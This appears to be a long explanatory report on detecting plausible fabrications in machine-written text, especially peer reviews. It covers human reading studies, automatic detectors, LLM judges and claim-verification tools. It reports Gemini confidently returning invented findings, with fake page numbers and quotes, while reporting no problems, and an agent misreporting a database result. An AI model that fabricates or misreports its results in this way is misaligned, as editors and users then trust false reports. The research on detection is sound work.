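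The illusion may be stronger when text is easy to read. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found that people were more likely to notice the false name when the question was in a hard-to-read font. Polished machine-written prose might make false names harder to notice, but the experiments varied only the font, not the writing style.

A false name that readers don't notice can also change what they remember. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people later answered direct questions such as who took the animals on the Ark. They gave the false name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in an earlier question, and about 3% if they had not. The test came only minutes later, so the effect may fade. But an area chair who writes a meta-review soon after reading a false dataset name could remember it as the one in the paper.

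### Overlooking an error and having no way to know

A semantic illusion requires knowledge, because somebody who has never heard of Noah and answers "two" hasn't overlooked anything. Researchers therefore check afterwards whether participants know the relevant facts, such as who took the animals on the Ark, and exclude the trick questions for those who don't. When Speckmann and Unkelbach did this, the illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%, so nearly all of the effect in these trivia experiments was real overlooking.

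Technical prose is different, because many of its readers never knew the relevant fact. In the invented example, the paper tests Kestrel on HarborNews, but the review names CivicWire instead. The authors know which dataset they used, so if they miss the error, they have overlooked it. An area chair who skimmed the paper last week may vaguely remember a news dataset, and CivicWire fits that memory well enough. Someone who has only the review can't detect the error however carefully they read, because they have nothing to compare the name with.

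Readers without the paper can still reject the sentence about sourdough, so the gap between how often they catch absurd errors and plausible ones should be wider than in the trivia experiments, where participants caught about half of the strong impostors. Authors may do better than those participants, because Speckmann and Unkelbach cite work by Cantor and Marsh in which expertise reduced the illusion but did not remove it.

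A reader who knows the fact needs something that directs attention to the right detail. A reader who doesn't know it needs the passage from the paper, but may still accept a loose match if the passage is long or hard to find, so it helps to put the claim and the relevant sentence side by side.

### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Even people who wrote the source document miss some kinds of invented detail. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) examines how scientists judge a language model's answers about their own work.

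The researchers first built a list of error types. Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and the team sorted the faults in the model's answers. After additions from later sessions, the final list had 20 error patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers and hallucinations.

They then recruited ten other scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model much weaker than current ones, was given sentences retrieved from the papers and answered the questions. In a two-hour session, each expert first read the answers and commented aloud on anything wrong, then went through them again with an inventory of 34 questions, based on the schema, about specific kinds of error.

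The table shows how many of the ten experts reported each kind of error in each part.

| Kind of error | Unaided | With the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented or wrongly defined terminology | 1 | 0 |
| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Nonexistent pages, sections, tables or figures | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

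The experts were good at spotting errors of meaning. One asked what a diffractive optic is, and the answer said that it works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, but did not mention diffraction. The expert objected at once that a diffractive optic works by diffraction, as its name indicates. The answer would have sounded competent to most other readers.

The experts were much worse at spotting false citation details, such as wrong authors, journals or page numbers. Only one set out to check the citations. Others found errors by chance, including one who noticed a mistake in their own name. The table of results lists eight experts who reported false citation details with the inventory, but the text names only five.

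Partial matching probably isn't the main reason the experts missed invented citation details. Few scientists remember the page numbers of the papers they cite, so the experts would have had to look them up. All ten did compare answers with their papers, but they focused on numbers, figures and technical content. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know that models often invent citation details, and that checking them was tedious in a limited session. The inventory may have helped by showing them where to look.

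The result for terminology is harder to interpret. One expert noticed an invented or wrongly defined term unaided, and none did with the inventory. Either the answers contained few such errors, or the experts missed them both times. Nobody can tell which, because the researchers did not plant the errors and don't know how many there were. Such errors did occur in the first stage of the project. In one answer, the model expanded "BVI noise", a kind of noise from rotor blades, as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and carried the mistake into the rest of its explanation.

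The inventory's benefit is also uncertain. The experts always used it on their second reading, and no comparison group read the answers twice without it, so some of the additional errors might have turned up on any second reading. But the increase was large for citations, with little change elsewhere, as one would expect if the inventory drew attention to something the experts had ignored. The experts also found the inventory tiring.

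These readers were close to ideal because they had written the papers, had them at hand and knew they were evaluating a machine. An area chair also has the paper but did not write it and may not know that a machine wrote the review.

### Giving readers something to check against

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to test what happens when ordinary readers get outside evidence. They had 560 people in the United States rate answers to general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. For each question, the researchers had a language model write a genuine answer, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major one. They checked the answers by hand and used two models to confirm that neither false version was consistent with the genuine one.

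Each participant saw nine questions, with three answers of each type, and rated each answer's accuracy and their confidence in that rating from 1 to 5. A control group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third group had to run a search themselves.

| | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
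| **Accuracy rating** | | | |
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results provided | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| **Confidence in the rating** | | | |
| No search results | 3.91 | 3.53 | 3.74 |
| Results provided | 4.09 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Own search | 4.32 | 3.73 | 3.90 |

Without search results, people rated answers with a minor hallucination only 0.32 points below genuine ones. The gap for major hallucinations was three times as large. Search results roughly doubled the gap for minor hallucinations, to 0.62 points when the researchers provided them and 0.74 when participants searched for themselves. Both groups with search results rated false answers lower than the group without them did, but only the people who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher.

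Even with evidence available, the average rating for a minor hallucination stayed above the middle of the scale. This average doesn't show how many participants missed the error, because a mostly correct answer arguably deserves a 3 or 4 even from someone who noticed the mistake. Asking participants which part of the answer was wrong would have measured detection more directly.

Minor hallucinations seem to have left people somewhat uneasy. In all three groups, people rated their confidence lowest for answers that contained them. Searching made people more confident about genuine answers, but the groups showed no statistically reliable difference in confidence about minor hallucinations.

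People who enjoy analytical thinking were better at recognizing major hallucinations but no better at recognizing minor ones, although they were more confident in all their ratings. Money, another source of motivation, also did little to help people catch subtle errors in the Moses experiments.

Nahar and colleagues did not test what participants already knew, so we can't tell from the study whether people overlooked errors or didn't know the correct facts. Search results may have supplied missing facts or prompted people to compare details they would otherwise have passed over. The search results were also unusually good, since about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer.

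A web search would rarely help a reader catch a plausible false name in a peer review. For example, searching for "relation extraction" would turn up a real task, which could make the false claim that the authors tested Kestrel on it look more credible.

### The cues people say they use

In everyday use, many people decide whether to check a machine's answer by whether it seems wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using open and multiple-choice questions. "Calibrated trust" means relying on a system as much as its performance justifies.

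About two-thirds of those who used language models said they had encountered hallucinations. Of these, 58% said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One participant described answers that were inconsistent or plainly wrong. In the survey, 38% said they always check a model's answers, 51% said they check selectively, and 11% said they never check. One selective checker said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me".

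The list of cues is biased toward errors that are easy to spot, because people can report only the hallucinations they noticed. It is therefore little help in understanding the errors they missed. Some participants recognized this problem. Fourteen percent were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and one wrote that they hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule it out.

A plausible fabrication gives a reader none of these cues. The sentence about CivicWire is as well written as the correct one. It is consistent with the rest of the review, particularly if the reviewer uses the same false name throughout, and a paper about news could easily use a news dataset. "Span-lattice calibration" may even seem more expert than a plain description of the method. A reader who checks only what seems wrong will check the sourdough sentence but not the other two.

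Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that readers can miss errors when they know little about the topic and nothing feels wrong. Yet they also recommend relying on intuition about coherence and plausibility, especially when checking isn't feasible. That may be reasonable for a clumsy or contradictory answer, but it would fail for a swapped dataset name, because the swap leaves the text coherent and plausible.

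Readers would do better to choose which details to check by their type, even when they sound natural. Dataset names, tasks, technical terms, numbers and citations can all be looked up, and the NASA scientists found many more false citation details once they had a list of what to look for. An area chair will learn more about a review's reliability by comparing three such details with the paper than by rereading the whole review for anything odd.

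## Which kinds of error do automatic checkers catch, and which do they miss?

What an automatic checker misses depends on what it measures, whereas people notice absurd errors and overlook plausible ones. Some checkers easily find invented details but miss plain contradictions. Others reject many true sentences because they contain "not". Language models given the whole source document can catch most planted errors of several kinds, although the main evidence for this is a fairly small test.

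### What each kind of error changes

Many checkers measure how similar a claim is to the source document by converting both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and comparing them. An entailment model labels a claim "neutral" when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Resampling methods, such as the widely used SelfCheckGPT, have a model generate its text several more times and test whether the new versions agree with the first. An LLM judge may use any of these signals, and its verdict alone doesn't show which.

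The table applies the first two measures to the invented sentences about Kestrel, a program tested only on named-entity recognition with the HarborNews dataset. The entries are expected results and have not been measured.

| Version | Similarity to the paper | Likely entailment verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (sourdough) | Very low | Neutral |
| Negated | High | Contradiction |
| Name-swapped (CivicWire) | High | Neutral or contradiction |
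| Task-swapped (relation extraction) | High | Neutral or contradiction |
| Invented terminology (span-lattice calibration) | High | Neutral |

An entailment model should give the same verdict on the sourdough sentence and the sentence about span-lattice calibration, because the paper neither supports nor contradicts either one. A similarity score easily separates the two, but it detects negation poorly because adding "do not" to a sentence leaves almost every other word in place.

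An entailment model's verdict on a swapped name is harder to predict. If a paper contains the sentence "We test Kestrel on HarborNews" and the generated text replaces HarborNews with CivicWire, a model given only that sentence should output "neutral", because Kestrel could have been tested on both datasets. To output "contradiction", the model also needs a passage showing that no other dataset was used. A plausible fabrication can therefore keep a high similarity score without being labeled a contradiction.

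Resampling exposes an error only if the model doesn't repeat it. A model that picks a dataset name almost at random will probably pick a different one next time. But if it strongly associates CivicWire with news articles, it may name CivicWire in every version.

A checker that flags only contradictions will miss invented terms. Flagging neutral verdicts as well will catch those terms, but it will also flag some fair criticism. Lin and colleagues found that existing detectors struggle to tell hallucinations from legitimate criticism.

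### Contradictions can be harder to find than inventions

Two studies from 2026 found that contradictions are harder for some common detectors to catch. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they are easier to detect, because they conflict with something in the source, and entailment checks or overlap with the source can sometimes reveal the conflict.

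Both studies used RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 answers that language models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked the unsupported words in each answer and recorded whether each error conflicts with the material or has no basis in it, and whether it is evident or subtle.

*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) compared detectors on 1,350 of these answers. Kaman scored links between words, such as "fire" and "extinguish", because in many errors the words are right but the link between them is wrong. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated link a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

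The entailment model scored 0.806 on subtle inventions but only 0.666 on evident contradictions. SelfCheckGPT did better on evident contradictions, at 0.735, but trailed the entailment model by at least 0.18 on subtle inventions. According to Kaman, it trailed because models tend to invent the same detail each time, so new versions of the text rarely contradict the original.

The entailment model often missed contradictions. Kaman converted its output into shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. The table shows the average shares for each kind of link, with disbelief calculated from the other two.

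| Link | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicted by the source | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

Invented links produced mostly uncertainty, as expected from neutral verdicts. But contradicted links produced considerably more belief than invented ones, and no more disbelief. A likely reason is that a contradictory sentence often repeats most of the source correctly and changes only one detail.

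Combining the signals helped a little. A reader who checked the riskiest fifth of links would find 60% of the hallucinated ones with Kaman's combined score, 57% with the entailment model alone and 50% with SelfCheckGPT. These results come from a single dataset of answers from small open models released in 2023. The entailment model is also old, and it did worse when the source was structured data instead of prose, which could matter for claims about a paper's tables.

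In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) found a much larger gap with a similarity-based detector. They trained a small language model to hide each word of an answer and look for a matching word in the source. The detector flagged the hidden word if the best match was weak. Measured by the amount of marked text, it found 76% of evident inventions and 83% of subtle ones, but only 16% of evident contradictions and 18% of subtle ones.

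Two of their examples show why contradictions are difficult to detect. One answer said that a law applies to employers with "twenty" or more employees, but the source said "four to fifteen". The detector found only a weak match between "twenty" and "four", so it correctly flagged "twenty". Another answer said that a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws, but according to the source it opposed them. The surrounding words were so similar that the detector found a strong match and did not flag the error.

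The detector had high recall on inventions, but more than half of the text it flagged was sound. It also did much worse on news summaries than on answers to questions, finding only 38% of subtle inventions in the summaries.

These findings suggest that some plausible fabrications in a review will be easier to detect than others. "CivicWire" in an otherwise accurate sentence resembles the contradictions in RAGTruth, because the paper contains a nearly identical sentence with a different name. The paper contains nothing similar to a freestanding claim about span-lattice calibration, so a similarity check may find that claim more easily. This is still a prediction, because neither study tested reviews.

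### An LLM judge with the whole source

A capable language model with the full source in its input can do better on both kinds of error. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), by Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a method for finding questions that meeting assistants answer badly, and it tested GPT-5.2 as such a judge. The researchers took 239 answers that the judge had already rated as good, covering 20 meetings, and had GPT-5.2 insert one error into each. The judge then received the transcript, the question and the altered answer, and scored faithfulness and completeness from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or lower on either counted as detection.

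| Planted error | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or time of events | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Statement attributed to the wrong speaker | 93 of 95 | 98% |
| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 | 95% |
| Fabricated detail | 15 of 18 | 83% |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 | 79% |

The judge caught nearly all swapped speakers, the closest match to swapped dataset names. It was weakest on changed numbers, often a single altered digit in an otherwise correct answer. It also caught a smaller share of fabricated details than of reversals, but it missed only three of each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

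The test provides little evidence about claims that the source doesn't address. For every planted error, GPT-5.2 had to cite a transcript passage that contradicted it, and the researchers' software confirmed that the passage was in the transcript. So even the "fabricated" details conflicted with the transcript, but an invented technique in a review may not conflict with anything in the paper.

The judge may also have had an advantage because the same model wrote the errors. A separate test used 90 good, weak and deliberately damaged answers, with expected scores set by a Claude model. The judge found 81% of the faulty answers, and 85% of its flags were right.

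### Negation can cause false alarms

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, found that negation badly misleads small language models. They took statements from existing hallucination tests and had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into each, which made true statements false and false ones true. They kept 1,950 pairs after automatic checks, then read all of them and corrected a few dozen.

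Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judged the statements before and after the change. Performance fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. On statements from dialogues, for example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 78% to 45%.

The models erred mainly by rejecting true statements. The table covers the negated statements from question answering, dialogue and summarization, of which 600 were hallucinated and 600 sound.

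| Model | Hallucinated statements flagged | Sound statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 504 | 78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 422 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B | 578 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 467 | 37 |

In Seo and colleagues' tests of negated statements, the models together flagged 82% of the hallucinated statements but accepted only 14% of the sound ones. Testing only the hallucinated statements would have made the models look quite good at handling negation. Reviews contain many true negative statements, such as "the authors do not report the training time", and these are often the most important criticisms. A checker with this bias would wrongly flag most of them.

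Some of the rejections may be defensible, because adding "not" to an invented claim can produce a true statement that the source never addresses, and a strict checker would be right to call it unsupported. The models are also small and dated, and Seo and colleagues did not test larger ones. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. The high detection rate for reversed claims in the meeting test suggests that stronger models find false negations easily, but that test had no separate category for true negative statements.

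Negation also affects software that scores summaries for accuracy. Researchers have tested such software by altering summaries since at least 2021, mostly with short documents. In 2024, Ramprasad and Wallace showed that simplifying or reordering a summary could change its score substantially even when the meaning stayed the same.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) extended this approach to long stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o make seven kinds of edit that should preserve accuracy. One rephrased a statement using an equivalent negation, such as changing "the method is effective" to "the method is not ineffective". Another added a true but unrelated sentence from the source.

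None of the six scoring programs was stable under all seven edits. UniEval, which scores summaries by answering questions about them, was unstable under equivalent negations in all three collections. MiniCheck, a classifier that checks one sentence at a time, changed little under most edits but was also less stable under negation, especially in legal text. Nobody checked by hand that every edit preserved the meaning, so some score changes may reflect real errors that GPT-4o introduced.

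### Absurd insertions and invented findings

Readers easily reject absurd text, but a language model searching for errors may overlook it. For *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on supply chain management and medicine: a typo, such as "efficency"; a reversed claim, such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations"; and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

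The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of these papers. They gave it web links to the papers instead of pasting in the text.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the first two tests combined, the model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, 6 of 12 reversals and 6 of 12 typos. Parekh and colleagues conclude that the model misses the most plausible errors most often.

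Twelve items of each kind are too few to establish that ranking. If absurd insertions and reversals were equally easy to find, a gap at least this large would still appear about 40% of the time. The insertions were also not independent, because eight of the twelve were the same phrase, "dolphin choir". A model that detected the phrase in one paper could look for it in the rest of the batch.

The test also differs from checking a review against a paper, because the model had no clean copies to compare with the altered papers. It could recognize a reversal only if the new wording clashed with the rest of the paper. None of the planted errors was a false dataset name or an invented technical term, so the results don't show how well the model would detect plausible fabrications.

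The drop to 2.8% in the third test is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Parekh and colleagues attribute it to batch size, but the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and one more paper per batch is unlikely to explain the drop. The total number of papers could matter if all six batches were part of one long conversation.

Another possible cause is that Gemini may have failed to retrieve the papers, which Parekh and colleagues call the main confound in their design. Gemini had to open every paper from a link, and if some links failed without warning, it would have had nothing to check. Repeating the experiment with the text pasted in would help separate this problem from overload.

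In the third test, Gemini returned complete tables of findings without reporting any trouble. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. Each invented finding came with a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation. The inventions resembled the real insertions in style, and for one paper Gemini listed "disco dance" where the researchers had planted "volcano dance".

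An editor who saw only the tables could not have told the invented findings from real ones, but searching the papers for the reported phrases would have exposed them immediately. That search would not resolve every apparent false alarm. For one of the single papers, the model reported six errors that the researchers had not planted, and they didn't establish whether these were real mistakes in the original.

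### Obvious, moderate and subtle changes

Small changes are sometimes no harder to detect than large ones. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on Chinese and English passages. They made obvious, moderate or subtle changes to Wikipedia text and to answers to factual questions. An obvious change turned an Israeli music duo into a Norwegian one and moved its founding from 2010 to 1985. A moderate change made an Indian actress Bangladeshi, and a subtle one cut a song's run on the charts from 29 weeks to 28.

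In the main test, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, without a source document. They could label a passage as containing an error, as error-free or as uncertain. An uncertain label earned half a point. Average recall was 87.5% for obvious changes, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones.

The score for subtle changes is probably higher because some of those passages contain several errors. For these, the researchers had a model change names or numbers and then add an invented detail. The song passage, for instance, also gained a false reference to *Variety* magazine. Each added error gives a checker another chance to detect a problem, even if the error is small.

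The models' high recall also came with many false alarms. Their average accuracy was only about 65%. If half of the passages were unaltered, the models earned only about half the available points on those. They also had trouble locating the altered words, with an average F1 of 39.5% on passages with moderate changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly the best model, with an accuracy of about 85% in both languages.

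Web search improved the results for a group of Qwen models, as one would expect if they lacked the relevant facts.

### Descriptions of things that do not exist

Qiu and colleagues also had models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of fictional subjects, such as an astronomical sect in a made-up kingdom. These descriptions are among the clearest examples in any of the tests of text that is plausible but entirely invented. On the 500 English descriptions, small models have higher published recall than the strongest ones, mostly because the scoring counts an uncertain answer as half a detection. The published recall and uncertainty rates can be used to calculate how often a model gave each answer.

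| Model | Published recall | Flagged | Uncertain | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 97% | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never accepted a fictional subject as real when it was described in English. They nearly always answered "uncertain", which is reasonable when a text describes something unfamiliar. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the example they gave of an "uncertain" text was about a little-known novelist and a regional prize. In Chinese, some weaker models accepted more than a fifth of the fictional descriptions as real.

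Qwen3-8B's high recall may only mean that it flags most texts, since its accuracy in English on the passages about real subjects was just 54%. The fictional set contains no descriptions of real but obscure subjects, so it can't show whether any model can tell them from invented ones. A checker without the paper has the same problem with "span-lattice calibration", which could be an invention or a technique published last month.

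In another part of the study, the models had everything they needed to find the error. The models read records of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in steps using tools such as search engines. In some records, the researchers had changed a plan, a tool request or the agent's report of a result. In one example, a database returned the ID number 5 but the agent reported 8, which is similar to misreporting a number from a paper.

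The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where the other 13 models were within five points of 50%. These scores are far below the detection rate in the meeting test, so including the source in the input does not guarantee a reliable check. The agent records may be harder, because a model has to follow a sequence of actions and judge whether each step makes sense. The researchers' inspection also found that only 84% of the sampled changes in the Chinese records were valid.

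### False criticisms in peer reviews

A language model that reads both a paper and its reviews may still fail to discount a false criticism. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter reviews of 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024 by adding false criticisms, making the tone hostile, or changing a favorable recommendation to a strong rejection. GPT-4o then wrote a meta-review from the paper, the altered reviews and the authors' response.

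When Li and colleagues added false criticisms, the paper's score rose by 0.06 to 0.42 points out of ten, depending on the instructions. They suggest that the model may mistake misleading criticism for thoroughness. But the score also rose when they damaged the paper or made the authors' response hostile, so the increase may have little to do with the false claims. Changing the recommendation to a strong rejection had the largest effect, lowering the score by up to 1.65 points, but it made little difference under one set of instructions.

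Scores measure detection only indirectly. A meta-reviewer could recognize a false criticism and leave the score unchanged, or repeat the criticism without giving it much weight. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether each meta-review challenges the planted claim, repeats it or leaves it out.

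## How is a review checked against the paper it discusses, and how well does this work on real reviews?

Software can check a review by splitting it into claims and comparing each one with the relevant passages of the paper. In published tests, this works well on statements taken from the paper but poorly on claims from real reviews. The poor results are partly due to the tests, because nobody has yet found a reliable way to label real review claims as right or wrong.

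*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) used an early version of the method to check summaries. A language model split each summary into claims and estimated the probability that the source supported each one. These probabilities were multiplied to score the whole summary. On one set of test summaries, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt. But multiplying the probabilities gives longer summaries lower scores. A summary with 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right, scores only 36%. The score also doesn't show which claims are weak.

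Newer systems give a verdict on each claim instead. *PEERISPECT* (Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2026) and *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describe two such systems for peer review. The teams overlap, and both include staff of Reviewerly, a Toronto company. Both systems extract checkable claims from a review, retrieve passages from the paper, judge each claim, and show the user the passages behind each verdict.

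### Splitting the sentence and setting opinions aside

Suppose that a reviewer of the invented paper about Kestrel, the program tested only on the HarborNews dataset, writes this sentence:

"The results on CivicWire are encouraging, but the authors never compare Kestrel with Tidewater, the strongest existing system."

The paper never mentions CivicWire. It compares Kestrel with Tidewater, but only in an appendix table. The reviewer's sentence contains four claims, and each needs different treatment.

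| Claim | Kind of claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper reports results for Kestrel on CivicWire. | Attributes something to the paper | The paper |
| The results are encouraging. | Opinion | Nowhere |
| The paper does not compare Kestrel with Tidewater. | Reports an absence | The whole paper |
| Tidewater is the strongest existing system. | Outside fact | Published research |

Splitting the sentence should come before filtering out opinions. Otherwise the filter might discard "The results on CivicWire are encouraging" as praise, along with the false dataset name. The filter also has to separate false statements about the paper from mistaken judgments, as Duarte and colleagues told their checker to do.

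Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so the splitting program replaces "it" with "Kestrel" in "they never compare it with the strongest system". Such rewriting can change the meaning. Ghorbanpour and colleagues' system removes hedging, which could turn "I could not find a comparison with Tidewater" into "there is no comparison with Tidewater". The reviewer's original wording should therefore stay attached to the claim.

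Splitting a review into separate claims can miss many of them. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model that is cheap to run. It found 59% of the claims on a reference list from a stronger model, while OpenAI's o4-mini found 82%. Later steps can't recover a missed claim, so if they caught 80% of the false claims they received, the whole system would catch about 47% with Qwen3-4B. By o4-mini's assessment, only 45% of the extracted claims made exactly one checkable statement, and 52% made sense without the surrounding text.

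### Finding passages and giving a verdict

The next step is to search the paper for passages related to each claim. Peerify divides the paper at its headings into passages of about 130 words. One search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Another compares embeddings, so it can match a paraphrase. A slower model can then rerank the best 20 passages by reading each one together with the claim, and the top ten go to the checker.

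For the CivicWire claim, either search would probably retrieve the sentence "We test Kestrel on HarborNews." As with any swapped name, the checker also needs evidence that there is no second dataset. This could be the sentence "HarborNews is the only dataset in our experiments" or a search of the paper for "CivicWire" that finds nothing.

Peerify's checker, a language model, then chooses one of four labels:

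- **Supported:** the paper fully backs the claim.
- **Partially Supported:** the paper backs only a weaker or incomplete version. For example, a reviewer writes that a method beats all its rivals when it beats most of them.
- **Not Supported:** the paper contradicts the claim, or clearly lacks the content that the claim describes.
- **Not Determined:** the paper does not settle the matter, or the claim is too vague to check.

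A good check of the example would end with these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Results on CivicWire | "HarborNews is the only dataset in our experiments"; no match for "CivicWire" | Not Supported |
| No comparison with Tidewater | The appendix table with scores for both systems | Not Supported |
| Tidewater is the strongest system | Nothing in the paper | Not Determined |
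| Encouraging results | None needed | Set aside as opinion |

The retrieved passages may be more useful to an editor than the verdict. Ghorbanpour and colleagues' interface lists the review's claims next to the paper and highlights these passages in the PDF. An editor can see the sentence about HarborNews beside the claim about CivicWire and overrule the software if it has misjudged the match. Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested the verdicts but not whether the highlighted passages help people find errors. The system can run on an organizer's own computers, which keeps confidential submissions away from outside services.

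### Scoring a claim by its best passage

The simplest way to reach a verdict uses an entailment model and no language model. The program pairs the claim with every passage in the paper, estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim, and keeps the highest:

score(claim) = the maximum, over all passages, of P(passage entails claim)

The program accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5. This makes sense when one sentence is enough to establish the claim, because the rest of the paper is then irrelevant.

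The check fails when the evidence is in several places. Suppose a reviewer correctly writes that the authors trained Kestrel on 8,000 articles, but one section of the paper gives the size of the dataset and another gives the share used for training. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text given to the entailment model | Probability that it entails the claim |
|---|---|
| "HarborNews contains 10,000 articles." | 0.10 |
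| "We train on 80% of HarborNews and test on the rest." | 0.15 |
| Both sentences together | 0.90 |

The highest score for a single passage is 0.15, so the program flags the claim even though it is true. Checking a review often requires combining evidence from several parts of the paper, because a fair remark about an experiment may draw on the methods section, a table and an appendix. Lin and colleagues give this as one reason off-the-shelf checkers did little better than chance at detecting planted errors in whole reviews.

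The rule can also accept false claims. For example, a reviewer may write that all the experiments used English text when an appendix describes a test in Dutch. A sentence about English articles in the main text may still score highly, and the claim would then pass because the rule keeps only the best match and does not check for contradictions. The risk is greater in long papers because each passage is another chance for a mistaken match. If each of 60 passages had an independent 1% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, a false claim would pass 45% of the time.

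Giving the model several passages at once solves the problem of the 8,000 articles, if the search finds both sentences. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues joined the top three passages into one text when they tested entailment models. Language models can take much more text, up to the whole paper.

### Why a claim of absence needs the whole paper

A single passage can prove that a paper includes a comparison, but proving that it doesn't normally requires checking the whole paper. A checker that scores each claim by the highest entailment probability from any one passage will therefore flag almost every correct complaint about missing content as unsupported, unless the authors admit the omission.

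A language model given a few retrieved passages tends to make the opposite mistake. A search for the Tidewater claim might return the paragraph on earlier research, which describes Tidewater but reports no scores for it. If the search misses the appendix table, the model will probably agree with the reviewer. Missing the evidence for an ordinary claim causes a false alarm, but missing the evidence against a claim of absence causes a false confirmation, which an editor is less likely to question.

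Such misses are common. In Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues' tests on statements taken from papers, the best search method put the right section among its top ten passages only 53% of the time. Tables may be even harder to find, because a row of system names and scores shares few words with a complaint about a missing comparison.

Checking claims of absence against the whole paper, including its appendices, costs more than checking them against retrieved passages. Peerify used about 21,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per claim with the whole paper and about 2,200 with retrieved passages. A conference could probably afford the full check if it ran it only on claims of absence, since AAAI's pilot generated entire reviews for less than a dollar per paper.

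Searching the paper for the exact name also helps. An editor can search for "Tidewater" throughout the paper, including the tables, and inspect the short list of matches. This works less well for a complaint such as "there is no ablation study" (an experiment that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter), because the authors may have run one without using the word.

The instructions also have to explain how to label a correct complaint. The models that labeled claims for Peerify's test set were told that "the paper lacks comparison with baseline X" is Supported if the paper does omit that comparison. The models under test were not given this example. They were told to prefer Not Determined when "the relevant evidence is absent without any contradicting assertion", which could reasonably apply to the same complaint. Some of the errors in the test may therefore come from different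 interpretations of the labels.

### Claims taken from papers

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested five language models on two kinds of claims. The easier set has 500 claims extracted from 100 papers, all labeled Supported because they come from the papers themselves. The harder set has 800 claims from reviews of 84 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. These have two sets of labels, one based on the authors' replies to the reviewers and the other on the paper. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the five models, and the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label.

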